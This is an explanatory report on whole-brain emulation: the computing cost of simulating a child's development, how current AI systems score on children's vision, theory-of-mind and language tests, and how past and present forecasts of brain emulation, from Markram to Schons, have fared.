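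Plasticity would have to be accurate over years. Suppose an error in a learning rule made a synapse 0.1% too strong each day and nothing corrected it. After five years, or 1,826 days, the synapse would be

1.001¹⁸²⁶ ≈ 6.2

times too strong. Real neurons have ways to keep their activity within limits, and a model would need them too. Recordings that last a few hours are too short to reveal an error this small.

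The model would also need a body and an environment to use it in. A child learns by reaching for things, falling over and asking questions, and other people respond to what she does. A recording of another child's life would not be enough, because the people in it would be responding to that child rather than to the model.

Builders who took this route could compare the model with children at every stage, checking whether it walks, puts two words together and stops making the false-belief error at the usual ages. But a fault in the newborn model might have no visible effect until a simulated age of three, and the builders would then have to correct it and start again.

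### Five years of computing

Five years last about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, so at Carlsmith's rates the total is

1.6 × 10⁸ s × 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s = 1.6 × 10²¹ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This estimate uses the adult rate throughout. A child's brain uses much less energy than an adult's at birth, about the same at age two, and then more. If compute scales with glucose use and the peak is as high as Kuzawa found, the average over the five years is about 1.3 times the adult rate, which hardly changes the result.

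The table shows how long the LineShine supercomputer would take at the 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s it reached in its ranking test and at the 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s that CerebroSim sustained on it. The last row uses the estimate for neurons as detailed as those in the mouse cortex simulation.

| Compute rate for the brain (FLOP/s) | Total for five years (FLOP) | At the ranking speed | At CerebroSim's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
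| 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 12 minutes | 18 hours |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 83 days | about 20 years |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²⁹ | 4,500 years | 410,000 years |

The shortest times are impossible in practice. To fit five years into 12 minutes, the computer would have to simulate each millisecond in about 4.5 billionths of a second. Light travels only 1.4 metres in that time, so processors at opposite ends of the machine couldn't exchange spikes before the next step. Adding more machines would not solve this, because what a child learns at four depends on what happened at three, so different computers can't simulate different years at the same time.

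Measured slowdowns are therefore a better guide than totals. At the Fudan model's slowdowns of 65 to 119, five simulated years would take

5 × 65 = 325 years to 5 × 119 = 595 years.

Raising a simulated child to age five in five years would require a model that runs in real time, and doing it in one year would require one that runs at five times that speed.

A slow model also couldn't interact with the real world as a child does. At a slowdown of 65, a ball that takes half a second to fall reaches the floor before the model has simulated 8 milliseconds. The model would need nearly 11 minutes to process ten seconds of speech, and its childhood would last centuries, longer than any parent lives. Its body, its surroundings and other people would therefore have to be simulated at the same pace, which would add to the computing totals above.

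Running the Fudan model for 595 years would not produce a child's mind, because its synapses, like CerebroSim's, never change. Neither model has eyes or hands or interacts with people, and neither starts with the structure of a newborn's brain.

Switching on a standard learning rule would not be enough either. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity changes synapses in response to patterns of firing, but in a random network with no senses those patterns carry no information about the world, so the model would learn nothing about it even if it ran for centuries.

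## AI systems tested on the abilities of young children

No brain model can yet develop as a child does, but researchers can give children's tests to AI systems that don't copy a brain. If such a system does as well as a five-year-old, its computing power is enough for the abilities tested, even if an emulation would need more.

*Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, 2015) describes an early attempt to give the verbal part of a standard preschool IQ test to ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts collected from volunteers over the web. Each fact links two concepts by one of about twenty relations, as in "a fawn is a deer". The researchers wrote short programs to turn questions like "Why do we shake hands?" into database queries. ConceptNet's score was average for a four-year-old but below average for children aged five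 to seven. It did best on vocabulary and on similarities between things. Its results on comprehension, the part closest to common sense, were among its worst.

Ohlsson and colleagues denied that ConceptNet's average score gave it the verbal abilities of a four-year-old, because its results varied so much between parts of the test. They also wrote questions that, as far as they knew, no AI system could then reliably answer, such as why it is bad to put a knife in your mouth. Language models now answer such questions routinely, but the warning against inferring an age from an average score still applies.

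### Basic vision

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 388 pictures with one question each. The tasks include following a line through a tangle, finding the odd one out and counting stacked blocks when some are hidden. Twenty children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from one school, had 45 minutes to answer a 20-question version. Sixteen adults with university degrees took the full test and averaged 94.1%.

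In January 2026 the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7% on the full test. On the short version it scored higher than the three-year-olds but about 20 points, or four questions, lower than the six-year-olds. Most other leading models scored well below the three-year-olds.

Those results were out of date within six months. In July, the Chinese developer Kimi (2026) published scores for its model Kimi K3 and several rivals. The models could write and run Python programs to analyse the pictures. In December, *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K3 without Python but with different ways of viewing a picture.

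| Who took the full test | How they could examine the picture | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | as given | 49.7% |
| Kimi K3 | as given | about 55% |
| Kimi K3 | enlarged | 74.1% |
| Kimi K3 | enlarged, with zoom | 80.8% |
| Kimi K3 | with Python | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | with Python | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | with Python | 90.5% |
| Adults | by eye | 94.1% |

Nobody gave the full test to children. If Gemini did about as well on the short version as on the full one, the six-year-olds averaged around 70%, and the best models now score well above that.

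Zhan and colleagues traced much of the earlier failure to how models process pictures. The encoder they studied divides a picture into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that the language model processes much like a word. In one photograph, four white stripes on a shoe fell within two tokens, and the model counted three stripes. When they enlarged the photograph fourfold, the stripes covered eight tokens and the model counted four.

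Another experiment used a row of small shapes in a strip ten tokens long. A simple classifier correctly determined the number of shapes from the tokens every time. The language model was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer than ten shapes, 27% of the time when there were ten, and never when there were more. So the language model received the information it needed, but could not reliably use it to count ten or more shapes.

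Chen and colleagues had suggested a different weakness. They argued that models turn shapes into words before reasoning about them, and so lose track of a line where it crosses another. That may explain some of the errors, but Kimi K3 gained about 26 points from enlargement and zoom, with no change to the model.

Letting a model zoom in is fair, since a child can lean closer to a picture. Letting it use Python is a bigger advantage, because a program can search a maze pixel by pixel, which no child does. Kimi K3 with zoom averaged 274 seconds per question on a set of five visual tests that included *BabyVision*, while the children had 135 seconds per question. When the researchers reduced Kimi K3's reasoning effort from the highest setting to the lowest, its *BabyVision* score fell from 81% to 58%.

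### False beliefs and hidden causes

Language models can also pass false-belief tests like the story of Maxi and his chocolate. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Kosinski, in which a research assistant wrote 40 new stories so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

Ullman had shown in 2023 that such success could disappear when a story was slightly changed. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside, and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 had passed the original test but often failed altered stories like this one. That model is now several generations old, so its mistakes are weak evidence of what current models can do.

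Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, examined how a model gets the answer, working mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. One group of its components tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another retrieves the word for the answer. They compared belief stories with stories about outdated photographs and with tasks that use no natural language. They conclude that general machinery for detecting mismatches accounts for much of the model's success, although the model may also have some machinery specific to beliefs. A correct answer about Maxi therefore doesn't show that a model has a special faculty for understanding people, or that it reasons as a child does.

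Causal exploration is a harder test because the child has to decide what to try. In a design that the psychologists Gopnik and Sobel introduced in 2000, a machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Under the simpler rule, any one blicket is enough. The harder rule requires two at once, so someone who tests objects only one at a time will never discover which ones turn the machine on.

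*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that language models in 2025 experiments reliably worked out the simpler rule but failed on the harder one. Adults have a similar bias, while young children explore with fewer assumptions, so the 2025 models resembled adults more than children on this task. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) describes a version for GPT-5 and five other models that uses the name "nexioms" for the objects, to limit any help from the published blicket studies.

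Newer models are much better at discovering unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to learn the rules by playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model released later that year, reports a score of 99.9%, with fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize later verified a score of 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% in the standard setup. Although the games differ from the blicket test, these results make it doubtful that newer models would still fail as models did in 2025.

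### Learning language from as few words as a child

A child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model does. Suppose that she hears 15,000 words a day. By her fifth birthday she will have heard

15,000 × 1,826 days ≈ 27 million words.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, beyond those used to train its predecessor. Although a token of text is often only part of a word, the model received several hundred thousand times as much material as the child heard.

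The gap is much smaller if one counts what the child sees. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has her eyes open for about 79 million seconds in five years. At ten images a second and 625 tokens per image, which is what an 800-by-800-pixel picture takes up in the encoder that Zhan and colleagues studied, she would receive

79 × 10⁶ × 10 × 625 ≈ 5 × 10¹¹ tokens,

only 30 times less than the model. Most of those images would be almost identical to the one before, so the figure overstates how much she could learn from them. It does suggest that children may make up for some of the missing words with their eyes.

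The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from roughly as many words as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2026 rules, which limit one track to 10 million words and another to 100 million, and add a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The 27 million words in the example above fall between these limits.

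The competition is less strict than it sounds, because entrants may go through the text ten times and use as much computing power as they like (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). Only 39% of the first year's text was plausible as a child's experience, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which also cites a finding that training on speech addressed to children does not consistently improve a model's grammar.

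*Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (Vázquez Martínez and Yang, 2026) tested language models on determiners, words such as "a" and "the", which children learn early and accurately. A speaker has to know how these words combine with nouns and when each one suits the conversation. For example, people usually say "a dog" when they first mention a dog and "the dog" afterwards. Children met the standards for both grammar and conversation, as did some very large models, but no model trained on a child-sized amount of text met both.

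Large models reach a child's standard after training on vastly more words than a child hears, but models trained on a child's number of words fall short. This is the best evidence in this section that equal scores can come from different ways of learning. Nobody has shown that the shortage of words is the only cause, because the small models also lack a child's senses and conversations with other people.

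Adding visual information improves some results. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) compares small language models that start with visual information to otherwise similar models that start without it. The visual information helped with the properties of things, such as the colour of a banana. It also raised a combined score for resemblance to human behaviour from 0.61 to 7.74. An extended version scored 12.19, the highest of any entry in the BabyLM competition.

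The project also released copies of its twelve models saved at stages of training from 1 million to 100 million words. Researchers could use these to check whether a model makes children's mistakes, such as the false-belief error, in the same order as children do. Dhole's *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) provides reasoning tasks based on developmental psychology for models of this size. The larger of these models do better, but *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* reports that they are still far from revising their hypotheses flexibly.

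Better recordings of childhood might also help machines learn one day. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes the work of Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, who fits babies with a headband that carries three cameras. Two film the baby's eyes, and the third films what is in front of the baby. Parents wear eye trackers too, and the family spends time in a laboratory built like an apartment, with nearly 30 more cameras in its walls and ceiling. The recordings can show what a baby was looking at when a parent named a toy, which a transcript leaves out.

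### Physical skill and lasting memory

All the results above come from pictures, text and games on a screen, so they are not evidence that a machine could hop on one foot or fasten a button, as five-year-olds can. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with five other systems in nine areas, including robotics, but it is a survey of computer vision. A robot also needs balance, touch and fine control of its hands, and a system that recognises objects well may have none of these.

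These tests also leave out lasting memory. Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters, which store what it has learned, before release. The model can still learn the rules of a new game within a session, because the record of play stays in its context window, the material it can process at one time. Spaun similarly holds a new pattern in its neurons' activity without changing its synapses.

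Kimi's K3 has a context window of a million tokens. That can hold weeks of the speech a child hears, but only 1,600 pictures of 625 tokens each, or 27 minutes of experience at one picture a second. A model can extend its memory by writing notes to a file and reading them later, which would let it recall a new person's name after a week. It is less clear that notes can replace the gradual improvement that comes with practice, such as learning to draw or catch a ball.

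### The computing power of a leading model

Kimi K3 also allows a rough comparison with the brain estimates. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them divided among 896 sub-networks called experts, of which it uses 16 for each token. If nearly all the parameters were in the experts, about 50 billion would be active at a time. Other parts of the network process every token, so 10¹¹ is a reasonable round figure. Each active parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, running one copy would take

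10¹¹ × 2 × 50 = 10¹³ FLOP/s.

Training takes about three times as much computation per token, because the program also has to work out how to change each parameter. If K3's training used 15 trillion tokens, the figure given for K2.5, the total would be

10¹¹ × 6 × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| | Kimi K3 (rough estimate) | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable strengths | 2.8 × 10¹² parameters | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses |
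| Running | 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Learning | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training | 1.6 × 10²¹ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in five years |

For the brain, the figure for running is Carlsmith's range, and the figure for learning is the five-year total based on it. K3 has at most 3% as many parameters as a brain has synapses, and the compute it uses to run is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. It probably still does better than six-year-olds on *BabyVision*, though it has no spikes, no connectome and nothing else copied from a brain. This is strong evidence that a machine can have some of a young child's abilities without being an emulation, and that those abilities do not require the 10²¹ FLOP/s that simulating neurons in great detail might.

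If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range, it performs 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in a child's first five years, less than a fiftieth of the estimate for training K3. Only part of K3's training went towards abilities that young children have, because the model also learned programming, physics and much else that no child knows. K3 also started from random numbers, whereas a newborn's brain has a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. The child's total leaves out whatever computation that structure is equivalent to.

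## Expert assessments and forecasts of brain emulation

Some of the dates set for brain emulation have already passed. The best known came from Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project and later founded the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European research programme.

### What Markram promised

In July 2009 Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he was going to simulate the human brain in a computer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *10 years ago, the Human Brain Project promised to simulate a human* (2019).

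Markram (2012) gave a more detailed schedule in a magazine article while his team was competing for up to €1 billion in European Union funding. He tied each step to the expected growth of supercomputers.

| Step | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rodent brain, cell by cell | 2014 | Blue Brain published a model of 31,000 rat neurons in 2015 |
| First exascale supercomputer | about 2020 | the American machine Frontier reached this speed in 2022 |
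| Complete human brain, cell by cell | 2023 | nobody has built one |

A rat has about 200 million neurons by Markram's count, so the 2015 model contained roughly one in 6,500.

His hardware forecast was much better. Frontier arrived only two years later than he predicted and used about 21 megawatts, close to the 20 he had expected. No working model of a human brain followed soon afterwards, which suggests that computing power was not the main obstacle. Models with as many neurons as a human brain have since run at Fudan University and on LineShine, but their builders had to choose the individual synapses at random.

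In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated the earliest year in which a $1 million supercomputer could run each kind of model. They gave 2019 for a spiking network, which they estimated would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and 2044 for a model that tracks chemical concentrations. The first date was too early, since $1 million in 2020 bought about 100 V100 chips, which together performed around 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of the requirement. Governments have since built machines that are fast enough, but they cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

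Critics told Markram that nobody could reproduce the brain's 100 trillion synapses without measuring them. He agreed that measuring them all was impossible, but he had never planned to. He proposed to discover the rules by which a developing brain wires itself, and then have a program build a brain from those rules.

He still defends this approach. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, he says that researchers probably need to map only 1% of a brain and can predict the other 99%. He adds that people could use Blue Brain's software to build even a human brain "if they have the money" for the large amount of computing it would need. He says that Blue Brain received 330 million Swiss francs and that, by the time it ended in 2024, it had built parts of the mouse and rat brains and small pieces of a human one.

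Nobody has tested the 99% figure on a whole brain. Rules reproduced many features of a small piece of rat cortex, so they may be good enough for a generic model, but they cannot supply the connections that an individual acquired through experience.

### What the Human Brain Project produced

The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and involved about 500 scientists. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, it expected €1 billion but received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU. The European Commission's expert panel counts the whole €607 million as EU funding.

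In 2014, within a year of the project's start, Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut much of its research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories left the project. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest to the European Commission, and several hundred eventually did. A mediation committee recommended that the project choose concrete, achievable goals and restore research on cognition. In February 2015 the project's board replaced the executive committee with a larger body.

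The project then put more of its effort into brain atlases, shared software and models of particular regions or functions. Its main results include:

- a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 areas of the human brain;
- a reconstruction of CA1, a part of the hippocampus that is important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses;
- two neuromorphic computers that outside researchers can use;
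- EBRAINS, an online platform with more than 1,000 datasets and 250 models;
- personalised brain models that may help surgeons find where a patient's epileptic seizures begin, now in a trial with 356 people in France.

The Human Brain Project did not simulate a whole human brain. The Commission panel's report, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), still calls it a success, judging it mainly by its aim of building a research infrastructure, and says it exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets. The report also quotes the original proposal's hope "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The results are much weaker by that standard. According to the report, work linking the brain's smallest parts to behaviour is still at an early stage, and most researchers lack the computers to simulate large models cell by cell.

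### Why the promise failed

Markram blames his colleagues, and told Scientific American that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision". The sociologist Tara Mahfoud studied the same conflict in research that lasted from 2014 to 2023, during which she spent six months in Markram's laboratory and attended the Human Brain Project's meetings. *A postmortem of the Human Brain Project* (Mahfoud, 2026), an excerpt from her book *A Brain for Europe*, describes a tension between the project's grand ambitions and a field with many different approaches.

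Others criticise the Human Brain Project's goal itself. The neuroscientist David Hansel says the project had no list of reasonable questions to answer, only the aim of understanding the brain. Yves Frégnac, who took part in it, says he sees "bits of the brain" in its results instead of a whole. In *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise*, an article reproduced on downes.ca, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay says people thought the simulation was unrealistic and "not even reasonable as a goal".

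The quarrels delayed the project and lost it good will, but better management would not have produced an emulated human brain by 2023, because the project had no connectome of any mammal to build from and no way to record most of a mammal's neurons. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that emulation is impossible, and much better evidence that a forecast can be badly wrong about brains even when it is right about computers.

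Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist who was not part of the project, doubts that it would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". That would help explain the dates, since applicants for very large grants have a reason to promise results early. The same incentive may affect newer forecasts when the people making them are also asking for money.

Some newer projects make promises that are easier to check. For example, outsiders will be able to see whether the Stanford Digital Brain Project collects as many hours of scans as it plans to, even if they disagree about whether the resulting model is a digital twin.

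### How the 2025 review scored existing models

Zanichelli and colleagues rated published brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all of them, and some features they looked for do not appear in any model.

Their scale covers what a model contains and what it can do. The table gives the two ends of the scale for nine dimensions. The last column lists scores for the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, based on the same definitions, but these scores do not come from the review.

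| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | Fly model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | random or artificial | accurate connectome | 3 |
| Share of neurons | small circuit | nearly the whole body's | 2 |
| Cell types | one | diverse | 1 |
| Plasticity | none | includes growth and pruning | 0 |
| Neuron model | no neuron-like detail | several compartments | 2 |
| Neuromodulation | none | interacting systems with feedback | 0 |
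| Timing | none | microseconds | 2 |
| Behaviour | none | complex | 1 |
| Learning | none | over years | 0 |

The fly model scores well on wiring but has no score for anything related to learning. The human-scale models are weak on wiring, because theirs comes from statistical rules, and they do not learn either.

The scale is useful for finding what a model leaves out, but the scores should not be added up. Moving from 2 to 3 on wiring means mapping every synapse in a brain, while the same step on the neuron model can mean switching to a more detailed equation. The raters were also not entirely independent, because two of the review's five authors, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov, build brain models themselves.

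Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that brain models are "severely data-constrained". The clearest support comes from the worm. Schons estimates that a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has, so for about forty years computer speed has not been the obstacle to emulating it. For a human brain, memory and communication would still be serious problems, but even if modellers solved them, they would lack the data.

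The most useful data come from recording an animal's brain activity and then mapping its wiring, but such datasets are rare. The zebrafish project that produced one took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019. According to the review, success in small animals would help justify the much larger cost of a mammal project.

### Forecasts for flies, mice and people

In his 2026 essay, Schons gives the most specific recent forecasts. He bases them on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses informed by technology trends.

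He expects an accurate, well-tested emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a zebrafish larva's or a fruit fly's, in three to eight years, between 2029 and 2034. He thinks this would take about $100 million, to replace scattered academic projects with a laboratory that records and maps many animals in the same way.

If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He defines a human emulation as an accurate model in a virtual body that behaves just as a person does. It would be a generic human brain, built from many people's data, without any one person's memories.

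Schons says these cost estimates could easily be off by a factor of ten. He says a mouse emulation could take ten years longer than estimated, and a human emulation 20 to 50 years longer. At the slow end of his range, the first human emulation would arrive in the late 2090s and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The Allen Institute gave less exact estimates in May 2026, writing that human brain emulation was "likely a few decades away" and repeating the range of three to eight years for the fish and the fly. Its article presents the findings of the 2025 review, which Schons led and the institute's Arkhipov helped to write, so these estimates are not independent of the review.

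In 2025 Jun Igarashi, who helped build the K computer's model of the cerebellum, instead based his forecast on past trends in supercomputers and brain measurement. He projected that researchers could run a cell-level model of a whole mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset's around 2044 and a human's probably later.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | accurate emulation of a fly or fish larva | 2029 to 2034 | about $100 million of funding |
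| Igarashi | cell-level run of a mouse brain | about 2034 | past trends continue |
| Schons | convincing mouse emulation | 2030s | success with a small animal |
| Schons | first human emulation | late 2040s | success with a small animal |
| Igarashi | cell-level run of a human brain | probably after 2044 | past trends continue |
| Allen Institute | human brain emulation | a few decades from 2026 | continued progress with small animals |

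The similar dates refer to different events. A team could run a cell-level model of a mouse brain on a supercomputer without showing that it behaves like a mouse. Igarashi's date is therefore more useful for estimating when the components of an emulation might be ready than when an emulation will work.

Schons's budgets are also tight. He forecasts $1 billion for a mouse emulation, or about $14 per neuron, which has to pay for recordings, modelling and tests as well as the wiring map. He forecasts $50 billion for a human emulation, or about 60 cents per neuron. This total is half the $100 billion he extrapolates for the first human wiring map alone, so his forecast depends on microscopes and storage becoming much cheaper over the next twenty years.

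Some early milestones will show whether the forecasts are on course. The mapping programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033. The zebrafish team had expected to finish its connectome in 2026, but the version it released that year is still a draft. A delay of a year or two would matter little to a forecast for the 2040s, but it would take up a good part of the three to eight years that Schons allows for the fish.

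### Whether AI will bring the dates forward

AI already does some of the research on brain emulation. The argument for shorter timelines is that AI systems will soon do most of it, so decades of progress could take only a few years. How much time this would save depends on which parts of the research are delaying the rest.

Tracing neurons is the best case for the argument. For a mouse connectome, the Wellcome Trust report allowed $200 million to $300 million for imaging, on top of the $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. If PATHFINDER cut the cost of proofreading 80-fold, as it does the labour, the total would be

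$200 million + ($7 billion ÷ 80) ≈ $290 million

at the low end and about $560 million at the high end. This one use of AI would make the map 25 to 38 times cheaper.

The saving in time is much smaller. The same report expected the project to take up to 17 years, and 20 electron microscopes would need about five of those years to collect the images. Suppose that AI did everything else instantly. The project would still take five years, so it would be only

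17 ÷ 5 = 3.4

times faster. Even this is generous, because the other 12 years include physical work such as preparing the tissue.

Using 400 microscopes instead of 20 would shorten the imaging to three months. AI helps indirectly, because the money saved on proofreading could pay for equipment. But imaging a human brain in one year would take 270,000 electron microscopes at the same speed, and someone would have to build, house and maintain them. Expansion microscopy could reduce the problem by using cheaper light microscopes, though technicians or robots would still have to process all the tissue.

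AI can speed up model fitting even more than it speeds up tracing. But Aster reduced the compute needed to forecast the zebrafish's brain activity without making the forecasts more accurate, and the AI-written program for the simulated fish handled an unfamiliar stimulus well only when it was given the wiring. Faster fitting will help most where good data have been collected but not yet analysed, and few such datasets exist.

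AI could contribute most by inferring what a mammal's neurons do from their structure and molecules, replacing measurements that nobody can take. Schons calls this approach speculative and says few people have explored it. He expects that studies to determine what data emulating a mammal would require could cost tens of millions of dollars.

Research on learning is the hardest part to speed up, because an experiment on how a synapse changes over a month takes a month. Electron microscopy destroys the tissue, so researchers can see each synapse in full detail only once and have to compare different animals at different stages. AI could choose better experiments and run more of them in parallel, but the animals would not learn or grow any faster.

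Schons similarly expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. He points to tissue chemistry, equipment costs, the ethics of using human brains and the years it takes to learn the laboratory skills. New discoveries could also add work, for example if they show that modellers need hundreds of molecular labels for each neuron instead of a few.

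His argument is strong for the next several years but less certain for the 2040s. By then, AI might have helped design much faster microscopes and made the economy rich enough for a $100 billion brain map to seem affordable, and robots might do most of the laboratory work. For now, AI makes the early end of his range for the fish and the fly more plausible. A much earlier human emulation would also require a large rise in spending on equipment, and fewer than 5,000 people work in brain emulation and overlapping fields.

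### Forecasts for a child's brain

None of these forecasts gives a date for emulating a child's brain. Schons and the Allen Institute write about "the human brain" in general, and Igarashi's projection is based only on size.

Markram came closest to discussing a child's mind. He wrote in 2012 that very young babies have some grasp of the numbers one, two and three but not of higher ones, and that a model of a newborn's brain would have to reproduce both the ability and the limit. He gave no date for such a model. Markram, whose son Kai has autism, also said in 2013 that he wanted "to be able to step inside a simulation of my son's brain", according to Scientific American. That would require a copy of one person's brain, which Schons considers more speculative than anything in his forecasts.

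A forecast date for emulating a human brain does not directly apply to a child's brain. Most of the human brain tissue and recordings available to researchers come from adults, and a model built from them would have an adult's wiring. No published schedule allows time to collect enough data from children's brains or to raise a simulated newborn.
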